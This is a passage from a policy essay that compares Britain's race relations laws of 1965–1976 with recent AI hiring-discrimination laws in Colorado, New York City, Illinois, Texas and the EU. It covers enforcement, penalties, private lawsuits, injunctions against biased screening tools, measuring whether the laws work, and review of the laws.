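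Callaghan refused to let a court order the sale of a house to a particular person while a case was in progress. He thought selling a home was a personal and sensitive matter, and that disputes over it should be settled mostly by conciliation. The disappointed buyer could get damages if the Board chose to sue for them, but by then somebody else might be living in the house.

The *Race Relations Act 1976 (Repealed)* (1976) gave victims their own right to sue. A rejected job applicant could complain to an industrial tribunal, which could award compensation and recommend that the employer make changes. Someone refused a room or a drink could sue in a county court, much as for any other civil wrong. A single act of discrimination was enough to bring a claim, and compensation could cover injured feelings.

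Parliament kept the course-of-conduct test for a public body seeking an order against future discrimination, but dropped it for an individual seeking compensation. The Commission for Racial Equality, which replaced the Board, could seek an injunction against a person who seemed likely to discriminate again within five years of an official notice or a court finding against him. This is better than the 1965 Act, which required a course of conduct in every case and provided no compensation.

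Direct access to the tribunal had its own problems. Legal aid did not pay for a lawyer there, and a worker who complained about his employer might have to go on working for him. The 1976 Act allowed the Commission to advise claimants and pay for their representation. It also let a claimant send the employer written questions, and a tribunal could draw conclusions from an evasive answer. From 2003, if a claimant proved facts that suggested race discrimination, the employer in most cases had to prove that there had been none.

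The question procedure would be particularly useful to someone rejected by software, who could ask which tool the employer used, what score it gave and how many people of each race passed. Parliament abolished the procedure, by then part of the Equality Act 2010, in 2014. People can still put questions to an employer without it.

### Fines and enforcers in the AI laws

Only the Attorney General can enforce Colorado's 2026 law, which makes it similar to the 1965 Act. Unlike the Act, it carries a penalty of up to $20,000 for each violation.

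| Law | Who can start a case | Financial consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 Bill in May | Director of Public Prosecutions | Fine of £50, then £100 |
| 1965 Act | Attorney General or Lord Advocate | None, unless someone disobeyed the court |
| 1968 Act | The Board | Damages for the victim |
| 1976 Act | The victim, or the Commission for some orders | Damages for the victim |
| Colorado, 2026 | Attorney General | Up to $20,000 per violation |
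| Texas | Attorney General | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, depending partly on whether it can be cured |
| New York City | City officials | Up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones |
| Illinois | The applicant, starting with a charge at the state agency | Damages for the applicant |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | National regulators | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

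The size of Colorado's penalty depends on what counts as a violation. In the warehouse example, the employer rejects 1,900 people on their scores. If using an unlawful tool is one violation, the maximum penalty is $20,000, or about $11 for each person rejected. But the penalty comes from the state's consumer protection law, which counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction, and on that basis the maximum is $38 million. A court is unlikely to award that much, but a business can't plan for such a wide range of penalties, and an Attorney General can use the higher figure to frighten a small firm into settling a weak case.

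According to the US Chamber of Commerce, Colorado's Attorney General has also indicated that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". This makes an early case over an honest mistake unlikely, although it is not a promise to wait until the detailed rules are final before enforcing the law.

Such a policy is reasonable for a few months, but a permanent one would again raise Soskice's question about motive. The policy also does not bind the next Attorney General, and Colorado elected a new one in November 2026. A statute can address the problem more openly by setting a date before which the state may issue warnings but not seek penalties.

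New York City's fines are small even by the standards of 1965. Allowing for inflation, £50 in 1965 is worth roughly £1,000 now, more than twice the city's maximum for a first violation. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so fines of $1,500 a day can add up to the $547,500 a year calculated in *Null Compliance*. But they reach that total only if an official finds the violation and counts every day, and the city has relied on complaints, of which it has received hardly any.

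A single $500 fine would not give the warehouse employer a financial reason to stop using the tool. If its staff spent five minutes reading each of the 1,900 applications that the tool now rejects, they would need about 158 hours. At $30 an hour, that would cost $4,750, so the employer could pay the fine nine times and still save money.

### Letting rejected applicants sue

The AI laws of Colorado and Texas give applicants no right to sue. People in those states can still bring claims under ordinary discrimination law, as Derek Mobley did against Workday under federal law. In Illinois, a rejected applicant can use the same procedure under the state's Human Rights Act as any other victim of discrimination. The EU AI Act lets people complain to a regulator and, for some decisions, ask for an explanation, but gives them no right to damages.

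The case for a private right of action is strongest where the public enforcer is small or reluctant. The 1965 Act left the decision to go to court to one official, who did not start proceedings in either of the first two cases. Colorado has budgeted for two days' work a week. If its Attorney General has no time for a case about a missing notice, nobody else can bring it, even if the evidence is good.

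However, a right to sue may be worth very little to an individual applicant. Under Title VII, a person who proves only that a hiring rule had an unjustified discriminatory effect can get back pay or a job, but no compensation for distress. In 1991 Congress made that compensation available only for intentional discrimination. Most people rejected by a screening tool have lost the chance of an interview and would not necessarily have got the job.

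Callaghan's "loss of opportunity" is one way to value that chance. Suppose one in ten applicants who pass the screening gets a job, and the job is worth $5,000 more to an applicant than his alternative. The lost chance is then worth $500. Few lawyers would take a $500 claim on its own, so a statute that relies on private claims has to let applicants sue as a group or set a minimum award. If the same tool wrongly rejects 3,000 people, their claims together come to $1.5 million.

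Minimum awards can lead to excessive liability. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a claim arose every time the restaurant chain scanned an employee's fingerprint without proper consent. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery.

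An AI fairness statute should include that limit from the start. With a minimum award of $1,000, the 3,000 applicants would recover $3 million in total, whether the tool had scored each of them once or 20 times. That is a serious sum for a developer, but one it can insure against.

The licensed trade feared agitators, and their modern equivalent is the claimant who searches hundreds of websites for missing notices and demands a payment from each employer. The legislature can discourage this by letting people sue for discrimination but leaving purely technical faults, such as a summary posted on the wrong page, to the regulator. But it should not treat a notice that never arrived as a purely technical fault, because the applicant may have needed it to learn that he had a claim.

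The time limit for claims matters more when software rejects a job applicant than it did when a pub refused to serve a customer. The 1976 Act generally gave people three months to go to a tribunal and six months to go to a county court. The customer knew at once that the time had started to run, but the applicant may learn only a year later that software rejected him. The period should therefore start when the employer tells him about the tool, with a longer final limit to protect businesses from very old claims.

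### A screening tool as a course of conduct

Soskice's notice in the window has a close equivalent in software. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a case brought by the EEOC. The EEOC said the company had programmed its recruitment software to automatically reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned down more than 200 qualified applicants as a result. One woman discovered this when she applied twice with different dates of birth and was offered an interview only when she gave the later date.

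Proving that a rule like that is a course of conduct does not require collecting the stories of 200 strangers. The only large difference between the rule and the notice in the window is that applicants cannot read the rule.

The warehouse tool is a harder case because its formula does not mention race. Automation makes repetition much easier to prove, but an investigator still has to show that the repeated use of this formula is discriminatory. That requires the scores of enough applicants to reveal the gap between 60 and 40, and then evidence about whether the employer can justify it.

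Frequent updates could bring back some of the old difficulty. Suppose the developer changes the tool every week and each version scores only 40 people. The developer could argue that each version was a separate course of conduct, and no single version would have enough results to prove discrimination. The law can prevent this by treating successive versions as the same conduct unless the developer shows that a change affected the gap.

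The other half of the 1965 test, that the defendant is likely to persist, may become harder to satisfy. A publican with a settled dislike of black customers was likely to keep discriminating, whereas a developer can withdraw version 3 the week before the hearing and tell the judge that the conduct has ended, even though version 4 may have the same fault. Under the rule the US Supreme Court applied in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a water pollution case, a defendant who stops voluntarily after being sued must make it "absolutely clear" that the wrong could not reasonably be expected to recur. An AI statute could put the same burden on the developer, which has the new version and can test it.

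The hurdle would therefore be only partly lower for software. Automation would have helped with one of the Attorney General's two reasons for refusing to sue in 1967, the lack of a course of conduct. It would not have helped the couple in Great Yarmouth. If the establishment there had used booking software that rejected every black guest, the Attorney General could have proved thousands of refusals and still concluded that it was not a hotel for the purposes of the Act.

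### An order to stop or correct the tool

The Conservative who thought an injunction would carry more weight than a £50 fine was thinking of publicans, but his argument applies more strongly to software companies. Suppose a developer sells its hiring tool to 1,000 firms for $3,000 a year each. It would take in enough revenue to cover a $20,000 penalty in less than three days. An order to stop selling the tool until it is corrected would cost the company $3 million a year in revenue. An order to correct the tool would also help applicants at all 1,000 firms.

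American regulators have already used such orders. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face-recognition cameras meant to identify shoplifters. The agency alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more likely in stores in mainly black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid paid no fine, but it agreed not to use face recognition for security in its shops for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms developed from them.

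A complete ban made sense for cameras that were leading staff to accuse innocent customers. Banning a hiring tool could send 1,000 employers back to reading applications by hand, with whatever prejudices their staff have. If the tool discriminates because it uses postcodes, the court should order the developer to remove them. The court should stop sales only if the developer does not comply or nobody can find the cause of the discrimination.

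The order must also be precise, with the same detail as an assurance about the warehouse tool. An injunction requiring a publican to serve black customers on the same terms as white ones was clear enough for him to obey and for a judge to enforce, but an order that only told a developer not to discriminate would give them little idea of what to change.

Delay matters more with a hiring tool than it did with a pub. Lorne Horsford waited more than two years for judgment against the Leicester dance hall. A tool that wrongly rejects 3,000 people a year would reject another 6,000 in that time. Callaghan refused temporary orders because selling a house is personal, but that reason does not apply to a company's software. A judge who is not yet sure that the tool discriminates could start with a mild order requiring employers to keep every rejected application and have staff read those that fall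 just below the pass mark. This would take staff some time, but those applicants would be considered before the case ended.

An order alone has the same weakness as the 1965 injunction, because a business that discriminates loses nothing until a court acts against it. The developer keeps two years of sales, and the applicants it harmed get no money. Damages compensate those applicants and give the developer a reason to test the tool before selling it. Fines are then best kept for businesses that hide their results, ignore an order or go on using a tool they know to be unlawful. The statute should set these fines as a share of what the tool earns, because a fixed sum that would close a five-person company might be a few minutes' revenue for a large one.

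## Measuring the effect and amending the law

According to Hansard, James Callaghan told the Commons in April 1968 that the Board had said of the 1965 Act in its first report, "The mere passage of the law probably decreased the incidence of discrimination." Lord Stonham had quoted the same sentence to the Lords ten months earlier, but with "possibly reduced" instead of "probably decreased". Callaghan's wording is more likely to be the Board's, because he gave the paragraph number. Neither minister gave a figure to support the claim.

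The claim is plausible. Callaghan thought most people obey a law once they know what it is, and a publican who had turned black customers away to please his regulars could now tell them he had no choice. Lord Aberdare expected a law on jobs to help employers in a similar way if they did not want to discriminate but feared their staff's reaction.

But nobody can test the claim, because nobody measured discrimination in pubs and hotels before December 1965. PEP's paired tests, which Heath says were Britain's first, came after the Act was in force and dealt with fields the Act hardly covered. To measure the Act's direct effect, researchers would have had to send matched customers to the same kinds of pub before and after the Act, for example in 1964 and 1967.

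Complaint counts cannot fill the gap, because there was no Board to count complaints before 1966. Stonham suggested that passing the law might by itself explain the low total in the first year. By the same reasoning, the sharp rise that followed would show that the law had stopped working, which he did not believe.

In 1965 several senior MPs had warned that a law would do more harm than good. Callaghan told them that experience had proved them wrong. This smaller claim was better supported, because the Act had caused none of the trouble they predicted.

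A legislature regulating software can get the measurement that Britain lacks, but it has to act early. A developer may change its tool as soon as a statute passes, long before any duty begins, and the old scores may then be lost. The duty to keep scores and results should therefore start perhaps a year before the other duties.

Even with good records, a fall in discrimination after a law takes effect may have another cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hiring tool passes white applicants 20 percentage points more often than black applicants in both Colorado and Kansas. A year after a Colorado law takes effect, the gap is 8 points in Colorado and 15 in Kansas. It fell by 12 points in Colorado and 5 in Kansas, so the law may account for about 7 points of Colorado's fall. But if the developer corrects the tool and sells the same version in both states, the gap will fall equally in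 both, and the comparison will show no effect even if the law prompted the correction. The regulator would then need to know when and why the developer made the change.

### From a private Bill to the 1968 Act

Maurice Orbach, a backbencher, made the first attempt to widen the Act. In December 1966 he reminded the Commons that Soskice had called the 1965 Act experimental (Hansard, 1966). His Bill would have covered shops, jobs, housing, insurance and credit, with exceptions for private households and for landlords who shared facilities with their tenants.

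Orbach also wanted a much stronger Board, with seven or eight members, including a lawyer, and the power to hold hearings, summon witnesses and take evidence on oath. It could have ordered an offender to pay damages, and a county court would have enforced the order. The Bill failed, and Parliament never gave the Board most of these powers.

The Board was pressing for change too. When its members took office in 1966, they insisted on being free to recommend amendments in their first annual report, as Mark Bonham Carter recalled in the London Review of Books. One member was the cricketer Learie Constantine, whom a London hotel had refused a room during the war, according to *Sixty Not Out* in the same publication.

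PEP had little time to produce the evidence that Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, wanted. Everyone assumed that the government would not want a controversial race Bill close to a general election, so 1968 was the last practical year for one. Luckily, the survey came out when there was little other news, and it reached the front page of every major paper.

The Board and the National Committee for Commonwealth Immigrants wanted to know whether Britain needed further legislation and what kind would work. A committee under Professor Harry Street studied anti-discrimination laws abroad. According to Sooben, its report on American law indicated that further legislation was feasible and desirable.

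The 1968 Act covered nearly everything the excluded complaints had been about. Callaghan's examples included jobs, housing, shops, boarding houses, holiday camps, estate agents, mortgages and interviews with bank managers. The Board grew from three members to as many as 12 and could now go to court itself. Parliament also set up a separate Community Relations Commission to encourage good relations between communities.

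Some of the new procedures were weaker than the list of subjects suggests. The Board had to pass a complaint about a job to the employment minister, who sent it to the industry's disputes machinery if she thought that suitable. The employers and unions who ran the machinery had four weeks to settle the case, or longer if they needed it. The Board could investigate for itself only if they failed. This procedure used people who knew the industry, but if a black worker's workmates had blocked his promotion, their union might help judge his complaint.

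The Act also covered government departments, which the 1965 discrimination clause had not. But when somebody complained about a department, its own minister investigated. If the Board was dissatisfied with the result, it could only criticise the minister in its annual report.

### The tests of 1973 and 1974

PEP repeated its paired tests about five years after the 1968 Act took effect. Riach and Rich's *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* compares the housing results using net discrimination, which is the share of usable tests in which only the white tester succeeded minus the share in which only the minority tester did. The job results in the table come from Heath.

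| Field | First tests, 1966–67 | Repeat tests, 1973–74 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a home | 60.1 per cent net discrimination in 228 tests of buying and renting together | 12.4 per cent in 137 tests |
| Renting a home | Included in the figure above | 26.8 per cent in 41 tests |
| Getting a job | Positive replies to 15 of 40 white British testers, 10 of 40 Hungarians and 1 of 40 West Indians or Asians | Applicants with Pakistani names needed 1.5 times as many applications as white British ones |

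The fall in housing discrimination is too large to be chance. With only 41 tests, the true figure for renting in 1973 could have been from about 13 to 40 per cent, but even 40 is well below the earlier 60. The earlier figure combines buying and renting, but this matters little because both later figures are less than half of it.

The two rounds differed, though. The first covered Birmingham, London, Leeds, Leicester and Slough, and used a West Indian tester. The second covered only Birmingham and London, and also used Indian and Pakistani testers. The sociologist Robin Ward had objected in 1969 that the tests did not control for everything a landlord might care about, such as a tenant's family or "respectability". That objection applies to both rounds, so it casts more doubt on the level of discrimination in either year than on the fall between them.

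Neil McIntosh and David Smith, who wrote up the second round, credited the fall to the 1968 Act. They may well have been right, but the tests cannot prove it. The Act took effect throughout Great Britain at the same time, so there was no British city without it for comparison. Landlords also had seven more years to get used to black and Asian tenants, and had read a good deal about discrimination in the newspapers, partly because of PEP.

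If the Act was responsible, it worked better in housing than in jobs, and best in house purchase. Bonham Carter said none of his colleagues would have foreseen this. One possible reason is that most house sales went through estate agents, who each handled many sales and had a business to protect, whereas thousands of managers and foremen decided whom to hire. If that is right, it is encouraging for AI law, because a few developers now supply tools to many employers.

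The job results are much harder to interpret. In the first round the white British testers did 15 times as well as the West Indians and Asians, and in the second they did 1.5 times as well as the Pakistanis. This drop may overstate the progress, because PEP had sent its first testers only to firms that immigrants had accused of discrimination. Bonham Carter thought that job discrimination had diminished by 1973. Heath is more cautious and does not compare the two rounds.

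Heath and Valentina Di Stasio analysed 13 studies of hiring from 1969 to 2017. They found no sign that discrimination against applicants of Pakistani heritage had declined, and the discrimination ratio was, if anything, slightly higher in 2016–17 than in 1973–74. The full analysis, *Racial discrimination in Britain, 1969-2017*, found only modest discrimination against white minorities throughout the period. Heath concludes that the 1968 Act was a turning point but later Acts brought little further progress.

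That result is discouraging for anyone drafting a third or fourth law, but it has limits. These experiments mostly recorded whether an employer replied to an application, so they would miss any improvement in pay or promotion. They also cannot show what would have happened without the 1976 Act.

Researchers did not continue the housing comparison in the early 1980s, when their survey relied on interviews and dropped the paired tests. Bonham Carter regretted the change because the new results could not be compared with the earlier ones. An AI regulator should run the same test every year, with the same kinds of application and the same measure.

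### The faults of the 1968 system

People also reported less discrimination when PEP interviewed them in the 1970s, but Sooben explains that many had learned to avoid it. Few Asians or West Indians had ever tried to rent from a white landlord they did not know. Smith thought discrimination had also become less open. The fall in discrimination in PEP's housing tests is better evidence than the interviews, because the testers approached strangers.

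PEP's other work showed how little of the discrimination reached the Board. More than half of about 300 large factories discriminated in some way, and only 8 per cent had taken concrete steps to prevent it. Among men with degrees, 79 per cent of white workers had professional or managerial jobs, compared with 31 per cent of Asian and black workers. Many Asians had never heard of the Board.

According to Sooben, people suffered tens of thousands of acts of discrimination each year, but the Board dealt with only 150 complaints in 1973. The 150 probably covers one kind of complaint, since the Board had handled about 1,100 cases a year up to the end of 1971. Even 1,100 cases would be a small fraction of the acts of discrimination each year.

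The law still depended mainly on complaints, gave victims no right to sue and did not cover indirect discrimination. In 1973 and 1974 the House of Lords also held that members' clubs did not serve a "section of the public", which put some 4,000 working men's clubs outside the Act. C. M. Woodhouse had warned of this loophole in 1965, saying that publicans might turn their bars into clubs.

By 1975 the Board, the Community Relations Commission and a Commons select committee were all asking for a stronger law. The Race Relations Act 1976, closely modelled on the previous year's Sex Discrimination Act, extended the law to indirect discrimination and gave complainants direct access to tribunals and courts. It also covered clubs with 25 or more members, and its new Commission for Racial Equality could investigate an organisation's practices without a complaint. Only 43 Conservatives voted against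 the Bill at its third reading, while the 1965 Bill had passed its second reading by 261 votes to 249.

### Did a weak first law help?

The 1965 Act banned discrimination in public places such as pubs, and within 11 years Britain had extended the law to most areas of public life. Many people at the time hoped that the 1965 Act would be the last step, but Peplow argues that its weaknesses provoked criticism and political action, which helped bring about the broader laws. Miller similarly wrote that it laid the ground for the more significant Acts that followed.

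The complaints made to the Board support this. Each complaint about a job or a room that a committee had to turn away added to the evidence for a wider Act. A government that waits for public demand before passing any law may wait a long time. Civil servants advised in 1947 that Britain should legislate only if some incident caused such a demand, and Parliament did not pass the Act until 1965.

At least one minister, Maurice Foley, seems to have seen the first law as something to build on. He and Soskice both believed that the conciliation machinery would work best if it also covered jobs, housing and education. *Parliament and the 1965 Race Relations Act* (Peplow, 2017) reports that Foley nevertheless persuaded Soskice that it was "important tactically" to set up the machinery within the existing Bill.

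However, the political situation had also changed. Labour's majority grew from four after the 1964 election to nearly 100 after the March 1966 election, and Jenkins was a more energetic reformer than Soskice. The government might have passed something like the 1968 Act even without the 1965 Act, though it would have had no Board to recommend it and perhaps no PEP survey.

Bourne is less hopeful, arguing that race relations laws made immigration control more acceptable. On the same day in March 1965, Harold Wilson announced both tighter controls and equal treatment for immigrants already in Britain. In March 1968 Parliament took seven days to pass an Act that kept out Asians from Kenya who held British passports, and the Commons held its main debate on the second Race Relations Bill the following month. Peplow also describes the 1965 Act as part of a "package deal", and adds that linking the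 two policies presented immigrants themselves as the problem.

Race relations law was clearly paired with stricter immigration controls in 1965 and 1968, but not in 1976. Sooben records that the Labour government of 1974 had by then relaxed several immigration rules, for example by raising the yearly quota for certain British passport holders from 3,000 to 5,000. Where the law did come with stricter controls, a paired test of landlords measures only part of their effect, because it leaves out the families who could no longer enter the country.

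Bourne also quotes A. Sivanandan, who wrote that the 1968 Act "was not act but attitude". Sivanandan thought the laws were meant to change public opinion more than to punish offenders or do justice to black people. Bourne accepts that they did change opinion, since people now tolerate open racism less than they did. The paired tests partly support Sivanandan, because employers went on treating similar applicants differently for decades. They do not support him on housing, where landlords and agents changed their behaviour.

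### Colorado's law shrank before it began

Colorado's AI law has become weaker, which is not what we would expect if weak first laws tend to grow stronger. The legislature passed a broad Act in 2024. Governor Jared Polis signed it but stated reservations, and he urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 they postponed that date to 30 June 2026.

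xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the Act in federal court with the federal government's support. In May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to begin, the legislature replaced it with the narrower law that is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Peplow's argument is about a weak law in operation, so Colorado's experience doesn't refute it. The 1965 Act applied for almost three years before the 1968 Act took effect. In that time publicans gave assurances, opponents saw that the country had not fallen into disorder, and the Board could count the people it had been unable to help. Colorado's 2024 Act produced no complaints or cases, so when companies predicted that it would be expensive, nobody could answer them from experience or point to an applicant it had protected.

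The better test of the hopeful reading will begin in January, when Colorado's law finally takes effect. New York City's hiring law has been in force for more than three years, and its history is not very encouraging. Researchers and state auditors have documented its weaknesses in detail, but so far the main result has been promises to administer it better.

Other states have strengthened their existing discrimination laws. Illinois added its AI rule to its human rights statute. In October 2025 California brought in employment regulations that apply its discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep the data for four years. Neither state's legislature had to accept a new kind of law, which may be why these changes lasted when Colorado's first Act did not.

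### Federal attempts to override the states

Parliament could amend its own Act whenever it had the votes, but Congress or a federal court may take that decision away from an American state. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws by an executive order in December 2025. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. He criticised Colorado's 2024 Act by name in the order. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the threat of a lawsuit can make legislators more willing to repeal one.

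The order also called for a federal law that would override conflicting state ones. A good argument for a single national standard is that a developer selling one tool in 50 states could otherwise face 50 sets of rules. The danger is that the standard will be weak and permanent. The 1965 Act did not stop Parliament from passing a stronger one, but a federal AI law that required only a notice and barred the states from requiring more could leave the country with its first attempt for years.

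As Bourne describes, the government in the 1960s offered a limited law against discrimination alongside stricter immigration control. Congress might similarly offer a limited AI law in exchange for ending the states' power to pass better ones. Anyone judging such a bill should consider both the protection it would give and what it would forbid the states to do. A federal law could instead set minimum duties and let the states add to them, as Title VII already does for discrimination at work.

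### A regulator that asks for a better law

Issues Online describes the Board's duty to monitor the law as the Act's "one saving grace". The Board had little power over landlords, but it could report to Parliament that the Act was inadequate, and its members did so at the first opportunity.

New York City's enforcement department, by contrast, declined to study why it received so few complaints about hiring tools, although the answer might have helped it ask the city council for a better law. Colorado's Attorney General can speak to legislators whenever he likes, but two days' work a week leaves little time for research. Drafters should require the regulator to report each year on what the law fails to cover, and give it the right to publish the report without a minister's or governor's approval.

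The regulator also needs evidence from outside researchers. The complaints the Board received could show only what the people who contacted it wanted, whereas PEP's research showed that discrimination was common among people who had never complained. Later governments made some use of such research. A minister told the Commons that the Department of Employment was associated with PEP's 1974 studies (Hansard, 1975).

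The Home Office did less. The 1968 Act let it pay for research, but it spent only £85,000 in seven years, which the select committee called paltry. The Home Office's own witnesses admitted that it did not know much about what was going on. A statute that merely permits research may therefore produce very little. It would be better to set aside a fixed share of the regulator's budget for research and to require developers to give independent researchers secure access to their tools.

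### Lord Aberdare's review

In June 1967 Lord Aberdare asked whether Parliament should review every Act two or three years after passing it, perhaps in the Lords. The Board had listed practical problems with the 1965 Act, and he feared that fixing them would have to wait years for another government Bill or for a backbencher to win the ballot for private members' Bills.

He proposed a modest review that would, in effect, deal only with administrative matters that raised "no question of principle". It might have corrected the definition of a hotel that defeated the couple in Great Yarmouth, but it would not have extended the Act to jobs and housing, the question of principle that mattered most.

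The EU AI Act goes further by requiring the European Commission to consider every year whether the list of high-risk uses needs amending, and by letting it add uses within the eight existing areas without a new Act. The Commission might add motor insurance this way. But the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so the Commission will have no experience of enforcement to draw on in its first few reviews.

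A drafter should therefore count the two or three years before the review from the day the duties begin. Colorado's legislators reopened their 2024 Act twice before it took effect, when they had only the predictions of companies and campaigners to go on. The review should cover the complaints that fell outside the law, the results of the yearly tests, and the cases the regulator lost or dropped because of the statute's wording. Unlike Aberdare's review, it should be free to recommend extending the law to new kinds of decision.

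A review also gives opponents a date on which to attack the law, so the duties should stay in force unless the legislature votes to change them.

The government must also have a deadline for its reply. The select committee on race relations reported on housing in 1971, and the Department of the Environment took four years to answer. A developer might release several versions of a hiring tool in that time, so six months would be a sensible limit.
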